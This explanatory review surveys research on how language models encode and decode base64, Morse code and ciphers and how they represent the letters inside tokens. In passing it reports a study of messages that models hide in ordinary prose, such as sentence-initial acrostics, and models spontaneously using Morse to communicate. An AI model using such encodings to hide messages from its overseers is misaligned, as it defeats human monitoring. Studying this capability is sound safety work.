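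*Base64Bench*, which Rich Barton-Cooper published in October 2025 as a short side project, contains 34 types of text, with 50 samples of each. The easiest are greetings and common words such as "Hello World". Technical terms, URLs, error messages and shell commands are harder, and strings of mostly random characters that look like the identifiers and access keys programs use are harder still. The longest random strings are about 3,200 characters long.

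Each model had to encode all 1,700 texts into base64 and decode all 1,700 from it, giving only the result. The models used no tools or written reasoning, except that GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting because its reasoning can't be switched off entirely. Barton-Cooper scored the answers by edit similarity. For encoding, he decoded the model's answer with a program and then compared the result with the original text. An answer the program couldn't decode scored zero, even if only a few characters were wrong.

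Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7% and GPT-5 got 65.8%. The smallest models, with around 8 billion parameters, could do almost none of the tasks, while those with around 17 billion began to have some success. Barton-Cooper left out Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they either refused the task or set off Anthropic's safety filters too often. He suspects they would have scored highest.

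Many of the failed outputs were nearly correct. If an edit similarity of 0.95 counts as success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rises from 75.9% to 91.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 73.7% to 89.7%. That threshold allows one wrong character in a text of 20 and none in anything shorter, so all of the gain comes from texts of at least 20 characters.

The overall percentages depend on Barton-Cooper's choice of types, since each type counts equally and adding another type of greeting would have raised nearly every model's score. The results for individual types are more informative.

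| Text | Encoding | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Common words and technical text | Good to perfect, except in the very smallest models | Even small models manage some |
| Random strings of about 130 characters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 42% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 58% |
| Random strings of about 800 characters | One success, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had any success |
| Simulated private keys of about 1,700 characters | No successes | One success, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

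No model encoded any of the 3,200-character strings.

### Recall and computation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 21 out of 50 fresh random strings of 130 characters. It can't have memorized the encodings of these strings, so it must have built them from smaller parts. Barton-Cooper concludes that the better models are doing something at least partly algorithmic.

An "algorithmic" method can still involve a lot of memorization. Base64 treats each group of three characters separately, and letters and digits can form only 62³ = 238,328 such groups. A model that had memorized all of them could encode any random string of letters and digits without regrouping any bits. It could also memorize far less, because each base64 character depends on at most two input characters, as the formulas above show, and letters and digits form only 3,844 pairs. Success on random strings therefore doesn't show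 whether a network does the arithmetic or looks up small pieces. Either way, it has to keep its place through 44 consecutive groups, which itself requires computation. Barton-Cooper suggests looking inside a model to find out how it does this.

The success rates also imply an error rate per character. By the same calculation as for the seven-letter words, encoding 42% of 130-character strings correctly means about one error per 150 characters. At that rate, the model would encode an 800-character string correctly about 0.5% of the time, or 0.24 times in 50 attempts, and it actually succeeded once. For decoding, the rate is about one error per 240 characters, which would give roughly two successes in 50 at 800 characters and almost none at 1,700. The model did decode one private key, which is more than expected, but the simulated keys contain a fixed header in capital letters, which makes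 them a little easier than random text. A small, fairly constant error rate would be enough to explain the collapse on very long strings.

Small models perform differently. Llama 3.1 8B could encode some common words but none of the more random examples, as one would expect from a model that relies mostly on memorized fragments.

Random strings would be harder than ordinary text even for a model that computed every group, so the concentration of the larger models' errors in those strings doesn't show that they memorized the easier material. A model that gets one letter of an ordinary word wrong can still write the right word because it is the likely one, as GPT-4 did in rot-13, but it can't correct random text this way. The hardest strings were also the longest, and the type-by-type results don't separate the effect of length from that of randomness. Testers could better distinguish memorization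 from computation by putting the same common words at each of the three alignments and comparing the scores, or by applying rot-13 to the base64 text. This would turn `V2hhdCBpcy` into `I2uuqPOcpl`, removing the familiar fragments and adding only one easy step.

### A familiar string that went wrong

Barton-Cooper started the project after an accidental discovery. While writing a fictional transcript of a programming session, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a program meant to encode a small data record in base64. No program ran, so Gemini had produced the encoding itself. When Barton-Cooper decoded it, most of the record was intact, including an identifier of 32 random-looking digits and letters. However, one underscore had become a hyphen, and the record's longest field, a public key, contained many errors.

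He noted that this fits recall, since the key was long and random and so unlikely to appear in training data. He also saw that parts of the key came through well, and thought some computation might be going on too.

Comparing the two versions of the key character by character complicates the first point, because Gemini made far more mistakes in the familiar part of the key than in the random part. Every public key of this type opens with the same 50 or so characters, which identify the type, so they are common online. Gemini got the first seven right and garbled nearly all the others. It made only eight mistakes in the remaining 90 or so characters, which are random.

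A possible reason is that public keys are already written in base64, so Gemini was encoding encoded text. The correct opening, decoded a second time, contains the name of the key type, `ecdsa-sha2-nistp256`. The garbled version contains pieces such as "dra", "dem", "ent" and "er:", which look like bits of English words. Gemini seems to have drifted towards the base64 of more ordinary text, just as GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own" when decoding rot-13. In the random stretch there was nothing more ordinary to drift towards. This is weak evidence, since it is a single example from a model that was writing fiction and hadn't been asked for accuracy, but it suggests that familiar material can cause errors as well as prevent them.

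### Encoding and decoding

Most of the models in Base64Bench decoded better than they encoded, and the gap was large for GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 (the best encoder), Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 8B (near the bottom of the ranking).

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) reports a similar gap for other codes. It tested 15 models of up to 33 billion parameters on four encoding algorithms, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. Decoding was easier in most cases, which the paper attributes to regularities in the encoded string that a model can exploit. The exception was an algorithm whose decoding requires delicate arithmetic with fractions. On that algorithm, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 27.6% of the encoding problems but only 2.3% of the decoding problems. Which direction is easier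 therefore depends on what each one requires.

Encoding and decoding base64 take about the same arithmetic, but decoding often produces ordinary text, where a model can use its knowledge of likely words. That doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better at decoding random strings, with 58% correct against 42% for encoding. The difference might come from length. A 130-character string becomes 176 characters of base64, so the model has more to write when encoding and more chances to make a mistake. Its accuracy per character written was nearly the same, about 99.5% when encoding and 99.6% when decoding. The 58% and 42% scores also come from only 50 strings each, so chance could account for part of the gap.

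### Small models in 2026

The models in Base64Bench are now old, and newer small models read short base64 messages almost without error. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) mainly study messages that models hide in ordinary prose, but as a control they gave three models 87 texts containing a plain base64 string. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86 of the messages, and GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. The scoring was lenient. It ignored capitals, digits and punctuation, so a model could pass while getting these wrong, even though they matter in an access key.

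Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did very badly on the cipher problems in GardenBench, though perhaps partly because of how they formatted their answers. Still, the contrast with Base64 is consistent with familiarity mattering more than the complexity of the rule. Base64 is more complicated than most of those ciphers, but it is the same everywhere and appears all over the web, unlike an affine cipher with a particular pair of numbers.

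### Reading damaged base64

A wrong character in base64 changes at most two letters of the plaintext, but a missing one does far more damage because every later group of four starts in the wrong place. For example, the base64 for "meet at noon" is `bWVldCBhdCBub29u`. If the V is missing, a program that applies the decoding rule outputs "mi]" followed by mostly unprintable characters.

Models can do better than the program. In the discussion below Base64Bench, a reader described giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long base64 message that was missing one of two adjacent capital Qs near the start. Claude still produced a mostly correct transcript, but it made some changes. With the Q restored, the message opens with "CTENIDADE V", a misspelling of Ctenidae, a family of spiders. Claude read this as "CANDIDATE V". Further on, where the base64 was intact, it read "CTENIDAE" correctly.

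Claude also corrected some of the message's own spelling mistakes, changing "nerfe cable" to "nerve cable" and "obit" to "orbit". It left "Wab" unchanged but noted that the word should probably be "Web". The corrections help someone who wants to know what the message means, but someone who needs the exact text would have to check every word, because Claude flagged only "Wab".

Barton-Cooper replied that Claude may have handled the damage by comparing the text with words it knows, and that this wouldn't work for long random strings such as encryption keys. He hadn't tested this, but a test isn't really needed, because each missing character removes six bits, which leaves up to 64 ways to fill the gap. In prose, the surrounding letters usually leave only one sensible choice. In a random key, any choice that produces permitted characters is equally plausible, and there is often no way to tell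 exactly where the gap is, so even a better model couldn't recover the missing information.

He also granted that Claude's success was an argument against his scoring. If another model can read faulty base64, an encoding that a program rejects still has some use, and comparing the two base64 strings directly would be fairer than giving such answers a zero. The exact-match results would stay the same.

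Models can also "repair" text that has no errors. Tailor and colleagues took prose in which a model had hidden a message, for example in the first letters of the sentences, and edited it to change one character of the message, in one case turning "me" into "ne". Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the old message in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in only 4. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was decoding the message, not guessing it from the topic of the prose. Most likely it decoded enough to recognise a plausible message and then filled in the rest. These messages weren't plain base64 strings, and the test covered only one model, but the result suggests that near-perfect scores on ordinary messages may come partly from good guessing.

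### Answering and adding in base64

All of this concerns translation. In Hartmann's demonstrations, the chatbots also answered the encoded question, though not every time. Sometimes they replied in base64, sometimes they only decoded the question, and sometimes they refused. His questions were very easy, so a model that could read them would have had no trouble answering them.

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) contains nearly 100 tests drawn from Carlini's own conversations with models. In one, the model receives a base64-encoded question about which year followed the year of George Washington's birth, and it must reply only in base64. Washington was born in 1732, so the correct reply is `MTczMw==`, which decodes to 1733. Carlini describes this mainly as a test of whether a model follows instructions exactly.

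Several models replied `MTc3Mw==`, which decodes to 1773. The correct year, 1733, is `MTczMw==`. The two strings differ only in the fourth character, so the reply alone can't show whether the model got the year wrong or made a mistake encoding the right one. An encoding mistake would be easy to make, because the z encodes the end of the year's third digit, which is a 3, and writing a plain 3 there changes that digit to a 7.

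Other replies failed in more obvious ways. One decodes to "Hope that propose is the mind of a player.", which is valid base64 and fairly fluent English but unrelated to the question. Another is a garbled copy of the question, "Whather is after where george washing to born?", from a model that had read some of the message but didn't answer it. The marking is generous in other cases, because any reply that contains 1733 passes, including one that goes on to ramble about whether anyone can be sure of the year.

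Carlini's test doesn't let the model write out intermediate steps, so it has to read the question, recall 1732, add one and encode the result before it writes anything. Working fully in base64 would mean writing the intermediate steps in base64 too. Barton-Cooper mentions a post reporting that GPT-4o's ability to add numbers fell drastically when it did this.

The encoding itself gives one reason to expect that. Encoded on their own, 7 is `Nw==`, 17 is `MTc=` and 117 is `MTE3`, so the final 7 appears as `Nw`, `c` or `3`. People add on paper by lining numbers up from the right, but base64 groups characters from the left, so the same units digit usually looks different in numbers of different lengths. GPT-4o would have to convert each number back into ordinary digits without writing them down, or have learned addition separately for every combination of alignments, and its training text is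 unlikely to have contained many sums in base64.

The drop might also have a more general cause. The reader who tested the damaged message had noticed that models make almost no spelling mistakes in plain text but many more in base64, and offered two explanations. Models might use the same internal machinery for base64 as for spelling, in which case other abilities should be unaffected. Or base64 might take up so much of a model's capacity that it gets worse at everything. GPT-4o's trouble with addition fits both explanations, because a model that misspells words in base64 could also misspell digits, and one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

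## Morse code and exact letter-by-letter transcription

Encoding text in Morse code means looking up each letter in a fixed, public table, with none of the arithmetic that base64 requires. The difficulty is staying accurate over a long text. Reasoning models can transcribe almost every character correctly and still make at least one mistake in most passages.

### The code table

| Marks | Letters |
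|---|---|
| 1 | E `.` T `-` |
| 2 | A `.-` I `..` M `--` N `-.` |
| 3 | D `-..` G `--.` K `-.-` O `---` R `.-.` S `...` U `..-` W `.--` |
| 4 | B `-...` C `-.-.` F `..-.` H `....` J `.---` L `.-..` P `.--.` Q `--.-` V `...-` X `-..-` Y `-.--` Z `--..` |

To encode "tea", a solver looks up the codes for t, e and a and puts spaces between them, which gives `- . .-`. To decode it, the solver splits the string at the spaces and looks up each piece. Encoding loses capitalization because Morse has only one code per letter.

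The spaces between letters matter as much as the dots and dashes. Without them, "tea" becomes `-..-`, which is also the code for x and the run-together form of "net". All eight ways of dividing that string give valid letters. A wrong mark is also hard to notice, because turning a dot into a dash usually produces another letter. The alphabet uses every possible code of one, two or three marks and 12 of the 16 codes with four.

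Tokenizers can merge neighbouring dots or dashes, so a token may end in the middle of a letter's code. Such runs often have their own tokens because three dots also form an ellipsis and a row of hyphens also forms a dividing line. Still, tokenization probably obscures individual letters less in Morse than in plain English. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* found that Morse took 6.9 times as many tokens as the plaintext in GPT-4's tokenizer. If English has four or five characters per token, that is about one and a half tokens per letter of the message.

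### Morse and Caesar scored separately

The same benchmark tested seven models on decoding nine codes, with one solved example of each code in the prompt. The model had to identify which of the nine had been used. These are the results for Morse and for the Caesar cipher with a shift of 3.

| Model | Morse, exact | Morse, similarity | Caesar, exact | Caesar, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 1.00 | 99% | 1.00 |
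| o4-mini | 88% | 0.98 | 90% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 0.83 | 58% | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large | 14% | 0.57 | 8% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0.24 | 4% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.18 | 1% | 0.21 |

Random guesses scored about 0.19 on edit similarity, so the score in the bottom row is no better than chance. The better models did about as well on Morse as on Caesar, although Morse takes nearly three times as many tokens.

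The Bacon cipher is also a lookup table, and its text takes only slightly more tokens than Morse, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got just 1% of the Bacon messages exactly right. The benchmark's explanation is that Morse is common in training text and Bacon is rare. That probably accounts for most of the difference, but Bacon text also has no spaces, so the model has to divide it into groups of five symbols itself.

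Some models did worse on longer texts. Averaged over all nine codes, GPT-4o's exact match was 10 points lower on texts of about 300 characters than on texts of up to 100 characters, and GPT-4o mini's was 19 points lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only one point. The averages understate the effect for the GPT models because they scored close to zero on six of the codes at both lengths. GPT-4o's whole drop must have come from the other three (Morse, Caesar and Atbash), an average of around 30 points each.

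### SubTokenTest

Hou and colleagues wanted to measure how well models handle the characters inside their tokens, so they chose practical tasks that need little reasoning. SUBTOKENTEST has 1,700 problems in ten tasks:

- replaying a typist's keystrokes
- enciphering and deciphering
- converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences
- restoring text written with lookalike characters
- masking phone, card and ID numbers
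- laying out tables
- reading tree diagrams
- reading game maps
- judging Gomoku (five-in-a-row) boards
- spotting the differences between two pictures made of characters

In the cipher task, a model encodes or decodes a text in Morse code or a Caesar cipher. The prompt gives the shift for the Caesar cipher. For Morse, it explains that spaces separate letters and slashes separate words, but the model has to recall the code for each character. GPT-4.1 generated the texts at several lengths. The score combines both codes, both directions and all lengths, so it can't be used to tell which code, direction or length was hardest.

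| Model | Exact match | Edit similarity | Similarity of failed answers | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 14,971 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 10,103 |
| o4-mini, high | 38% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 24,118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.37 | 814 |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 554 |
| o4-mini, low | 14% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 3,404 |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. An exact answer has a similarity of 1, so for GPT-5 the average similarity *s* of the failed answers satisfies 0.40 + 0.60*s* = 0.96, which makes *s* about 0.93.

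GPT-4 got a quarter of the texts perfectly right but garbled most of the others. o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, rarely got a whole text right, but its failed answers were mostly correct. It would therefore be a better choice than GPT-4 for someone who wants the gist of a message rather than an exact copy.

Hou and colleagues also tested four models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, two of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). None got any text exactly right, and their similarity scores were between 0.07 and 0.12, below the score for random guessing in the other benchmark. Hou and colleagues gave zero to any reply without the tags that mark the final answer. Many of these models' replies probably lacked a final answer, since they averaged 18,000 to 26,000 tokens with a limit of 32,768.

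### Nearly right and exactly right

A similarity as high as 0.96 can go with an exact match of only 40%, because small error rates add up quickly over a text. As in the calculation for the seven-letter words, the chance of getting all *n* characters right is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of getting each one right.

| Accuracy per character | 20 characters | 100 characters | 300 characters | 800 characters |
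|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 2% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% | about 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 45% |

GPT-5's two scores fit this formula for texts of about 22 characters, the length of "The Renaissance period", one of the published Morse examples. But many of the texts must have been far longer. Not counting its reasoning, o4-mini's replies averaged 400 to 530 tokens, which suggests texts of several hundred characters. If GPT-5 got 4% of characters wrong at random, it would almost never transcribe a text that long perfectly. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in some texts, while others have none.

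The averages don't show how bad each failure was. GPT-5 could have got about 7% of the characters wrong in every failed answer, which would mean it often makes many copying errors. But the average similarity would also be 0.96 if, out of 100 answers, 40 were perfect, 56 had one wrong character in 500, and 4 were missing. In that case, the model would copy very accurately but occasionally fail to return an answer.

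Some of the failures may also come from the test itself, because the published Morse prompt has no rule for punctuation. A comma has its own Morse code (`--..--`), but many converters drop it. A model that follows a different convention from the answer key would fail exact match on every text with a comma, while losing very little similarity. This would help explain why GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini at its high setting all scored between 38% and 43%, when their scores on restoring disguised text ranged from 47% to 91%. This is a guess that a rerun with only letters and spaces would test.

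Many errors probably occur during encoding. "The Renaissance period" has 22 characters and its Morse version has 70, so a model has to write about three times as much when encoding as when decoding. The other benchmark tested only decoding, and o4-mini scored 88% and 90% on it.

Some high-scoring answers also got the meaning wrong. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.86 for decoding a Caesar text as "the answers judge to settle the dispute through binding arbitration", when the original was about parties who agree to settle a dispute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.93 on a Shakespeare passage that begins "No good at all that I can do for him", but it added "It does" at the start to make a complete sentence.

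### What the accuracy costs

GPT-5 wrote about 18 times as many tokens as GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1 about 18 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model in the same family. GPT-4 used fewer tokens for each text it got exactly right, about 2,200 compared with about 25,000 for GPT-5. But only a quarter of GPT-4's answers were exactly right, and the rest were nearly useless. A user can't tell which are right without checking them all.

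o4-mini wrote roughly 2,900 tokens of reasoning per problem at its low setting and roughly 23,700 at its high setting. The low setting left five or six tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer, probably enough to work through the text once but not to check it. The extra reasoning turned some failures into perfect answers. The average quality of the failed answers stayed at 0.81, though the texts that still failed were presumably the hardest ones.

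The longer reasoning helped o4-mini on most of the other tasks too. Its exact-match score on restoring disguised text, for example, rose from 20% to 47%. A few tasks gained little. On the keystroke problems, o4-mini used three times as many tokens but scored only about two points higher.

More reasoning can even reduce accuracy. Hou and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using biological sequences of 20 units. When the model was about to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they cut it off. Across seven limits from 256 to 16,384 tokens, similarity rose up to 512 tokens, stayed level between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell.

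In one example from the falling part of the curve, the model received a 20-letter RNA sequence and a limit of 8,192 tokens. It wrote the correct answer in the middle of its reasoning but kept checking, copied the original sequence with two extra letters at the front, and finally gave a 24-letter answer.

The curve comes from a small model that the researchers forced to keep reasoning, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 would decode Morse better with less reasoning. On the cipher task, o4-mini gained from using seven times as many tokens. The type of mistake probably does carry over, since a model may introduce a new error each time it recopies the text to check it.

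### DNA and keystrokes

The DNA problems use a similar table with only four entries. The model replaces A with T, T with A, C with G and G with C. The RNA problems work the same way, with U in place of T. The protein problems convert between one-letter and three-letter names for amino acids, such as P and PRO. On these biological problems, GPT-5 got 97% exactly right, DeepSeek-R1 85% and GPT-4 32%.

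GPT-5's DNA score is higher than its cipher score partly because of text length. The published DNA example has 42 letters. If that is typical, 97% means about one error in 1,400 letters, and at that rate GPT-5 would get a 500-character text completely right about 70% of the time. The rest of the drop to 40% must have other causes, possibly a larger table, spaces, capitals or the punctuation problem.

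Cutting o4-mini's reasoning reduced its exact match on the biological problems only from 98% to 86%, a much smaller loss than on ciphers. (The similarity listed for the low setting, 0.76, must be a mistake, because 86% exact answers guarantee an average of at least 0.86.)

The keystroke task separates two kinds of work that Morse code combines. In one half, the model writes out each stage of a word as it is typed, so "tea" becomes t, te, tea. GPT-4 got 90% of these right and DeepSeek-V3 got 86%. In the other half, the model reads a log of keystrokes that includes backspaces and gives the final text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 0% on this half, while GPT-5 scored 100%.

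GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote only about 20 tokens per keystroke problem, so they had hardly any written reasoning in either half. In the first half, the answer itself includes the intermediate steps, because each step repeats everything typed so far and adds one letter. In the second half, the model has to keep track of the deletions without writing anything down.

Encoding Morse falls somewhere in between. The model writes the codes in order, one letter at a time, and doesn't have to delete anything. But the codes it has already written don't spell out the word in ordinary letters. Halfway through "Renaissance", a model that isn't writing out its reasoning has to work out from the dots and dashes whether it has encoded one s or two.

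### Letters in the hidden states

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, contain information about a word's letters. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for a token. For each layer, they trained a separate probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the hidden state of a word's last token how many times each character occurs in the whole word. They left the model unchanged.

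They started with 39,831 English words and made three altered versions of the set. The first replaced about 90% of the letters with lookalike characters, as in a badly scanned or deliberately disguised text. The second replaced each word with random letters, and the third replaced each word with random symbols, including dots and hyphens. As a control, they shuffled the hidden states among the words so that the two no longer matched.

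The control probes had an F1 score of around 0.16. (F1 combines missed and false predictions, and 1 is perfect.) The real probes scored much higher on all four kinds of text. Their scores were low at the input, where the last token doesn't yet contain information about the tokens before it, and rose steeply within the first two or three layers. They then levelled off or declined slightly until about the 20th of 28 layers. After that, they rose again for the disguised words, random letters and symbols, but barely changed for ordinary words.

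The probes recovered more from ordinary words and symbols than from disguised words, and least from random letters. Caesar ciphertext looks much like random letters, so a model deciphering it is reading the kind of text whose letters were hardest to recover from the hidden states. The ranking is less certain for symbols because there were only 17 of them, compared with 26 letters, which may have made the counts easier to predict.

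Yet this same Qwen model got none of the Morse and Caesar texts exactly right, so having the letter counts in its hidden states wasn't enough. Transcription depends on the order of the letters, which counts don't give ("tea" and "eat" have the same counts). *CharBench*, another set of character-level tests, found that longer tokens made it harder for models to locate a letter in a word but that tokenization mattered little for counting letters. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses when it writes an answer.

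### Morse between models in 2026

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are no longer leading models. In August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues tested newer models on single enciphered words, and the best were nearly perfect. But a long passage has many more letters to get wrong.

Some newer models also use Morse without being prompted to. Li, An and Du (2026), in *Sanzaru*, had teams of three copies of the same model defuse a simulated bomb. One copy has the manual but can communicate only through a set of 42 hand emoji. Three of the seven models they tested used Morse. In one game, a copy of GPT-5.6-Terra sent "GREEN ORANGE BLUE" in 50 gestures, and its teammate decoded it correctly.

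The message needs exactly 50 gestures, one for each of its 36 dots and dashes, 12 gaps between letters and 2 gaps between words. The count of 50 is therefore consistent with a sender that encoded all 15 letters and left out no gaps. But this is only one short message, and errors in it would have been easy to correct. The bomb's lights and wires come in colours, so a teammate that read "ORANGF" would have known it meant "ORANGE".

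## What models know about the letters inside their tokens

Hou and colleagues probed a model and found the letter counts of whole words in its hidden states, yet the model couldn't transcribe a single Morse or Caesar text. The usual explanation for such failures, that tokens hide the letters, is too vague to test.

A network uses a token's number only to pick a row from a table. The row is a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. In Qwen3.8-27B, the open model at the centre of *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each. Training adjusts the rows so that the model predicts text well, and nothing in the procedure ties a row to the letters of its token. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "book" and "cook", which GPT-4o's tokenizer numbers 3092 and 171691. The words differ by only one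 letter, but their rows needn't have anything in common.

The model therefore has to learn spelling from indirect evidence, such as words that people spell out, rhymes, abbreviations and typing errors. Tokenizers add some evidence by accident, because they split the same word differently in different contexts. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) count 22 different tokens across GPT-4's versions of "strawberry" with varying capitals, spaces and punctuation. They consider this wasteful because the model has to learn the same spelling many times. But a model trained on the same word split in different ways can also learn what the pieces have in common. Two 2022 studies, by Itzhak and Levy and by Kaushal and Mahowald, had already found that models learn a good deal about spelling, and Kaushal and Mahowald attributed this to the variation in how words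 are split, according to *CharBench*.

### Rival predictions

Hidden spelling and multi-step computation can both explain why a model fails to decode a word, but they predict different results in other tests.

| Test | If hidden spelling is the main limit | If multi-step computation is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the length of words and tokens | Errors rise with the length of the token that holds the letter | Errors rise with the number of letters to process, however the tokenizer cuts them |
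| Give the model single letters | Most errors disappear, even without written reasoning | Many errors remain until the model can write out its steps |
| Look for the letters inside the network | They are missing or unclear when the answer is wrong | They are present even when the answer is wrong |
| Allow written reasoning | It helps mainly by spelling the tokens out | It also helps a model that already reads single letters |

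Both limits could apply at once, and more strongly to some tasks than to others. A model's tendency to produce likely text can also cause errors that look like the result of either limit. For example, a model that writes "stay" for "staz" may have accurate information about every letter.

### Spelling a token out

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied the simplest use of letter knowledge, writing a word out letter by letter. They tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B. For each model, they used every vocabulary token that begins a word, has only lowercase letters and is at least five letters long. The prompt contained three example words with their letters spaced out, followed by the token to spell.

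Llama spelled 94% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber spelled 59% perfectly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% through the fifth.

To find out where the models' knowledge of spelling came from, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding alone. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes got the first letter right more than 80% of the time and did worse on each later one. In Amber, they did badly even on the first letter. The models spelled the later letters much more accurately than the probes predicted them, so the rest of the network must supply most of the knowledge of those letters.

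Hiraoka and Inui then probed every layer while the models were spelling. For the third letter of "token", for example, the probe received the hidden state at the point where the model had written "t o" and had to produce a k. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped in the middle ones, and then jumped at what they call the breakthrough layer, a little under halfway through Llama. In three of the four models, this was also the layer with the most attention to the token being spelled. (Attention moves information from one position in a text to another.) The models seem to use attention at that layer to retrieve the next letter from the token.

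These results are easy to overstate. An embedding identifies its token uniquely, so in a sense it always determines the spelling. The probes only test whether a fairly simple classifier, trained on other tokens, can read the letters from it. If later layers look up spellings token by token, such a probe won't find them in the embedding. High accuracy in the last layers is unsurprising because those layers are about to output that letter. Some letters are also easy to guess from the ones before them, such as the n after "t o k e".

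A model that uses the letters it has just written to find the next one may not have a list of letters it can use in any order. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that spelling is a separate learned task that doesn't necessarily carry over to reversing a word or inserting a letter. Substitution ciphers suit a model that can spell, since they take the letters in their normal order.

### Counting letters and finding them

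*CharBench* comes closest to testing the prediction about token length. It asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, about strings of 4 to 10 characters and accepted only a number as the answer. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but they gave the right position for its first occurrence only 44% of the time and for its last occurrence only 32% of the time.

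When GPT-4o counted letters, its accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.009). It made more mistakes when there was more to count, with a correlation of −0.34 between accuracy and the true count. When the task was to find a letter, the best predictor of accuracy was the length of the token containing it, with correlations of −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last.

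Long tokens therefore seem to make it harder for models to locate a letter, as the tokenization explanation predicts, but the effect is modest: a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether answers are right. Averaged over the seven models, the position of the letter's first occurrence mattered more than the length of the token containing it (−0.306 against −0.230), which is consistent with models having trouble counting along the word.

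Counting also gives the clearest example of letter knowledge that a model doesn't use. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts asking how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. Most of the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

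Yet in most layers, probes could recover the correct count from the hidden state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. This held for words the models got wrong, and the probes were not trained on any of the test words. In Qwen2.5 3B, the model examined most closely, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer, so some of the information is apparently lost by that point.

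Datta and colleagues go further and argue that the models compute the right answer and then suppress it. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to its intermediate layers, to see which answer each layer favoured. The final layer raised the probability of the habitual wrong answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5 3B and 7 points in Llama 3.2 3B. But they analysed only prompts that the model had answered wrongly, so some part of the network must have put the wrong answer ahead. Also, even if a probe can read the correct count, the network may never have had it in a form that it could turn into a digit. It is safer to conclude that these models had the letter information and didn't use it, which is already hard to explain by saying that tokens hide spelling from them.

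### One letter at a time

A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, but its vocabulary also includes single letters, so an experimenter can feed a model "cat" as c, a, t without retraining it. The more common method is to put spaces or other separators between the letters. *CharBench* criticises this method because the separators add noise and make the text longer and less like the training data. Using single-letter tokens adds no characters, but the input still has more tokens than the standard split and is still unfamiliar to the model.

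In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three models on 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 91% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62%. None had trained on text split this way, so they must have learned a good deal about how letters make up words.

Splitting the input into single letters did not make letter tasks much easier, which suggests that hidden letters are not the main obstacle. Llama's accuracy at counting the most common letter in a word rose only from 66.5% to 73.5%. On CUTE, a benchmark that includes spelling words and inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping letters, all three models got worse, and Llama fell from 68% to 53%. Zheng and colleagues split the whole input, including the instructions, so some of the loss may come from models interpreting the instructions less accurately. Splitting only the word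 in question would be a fairer test.

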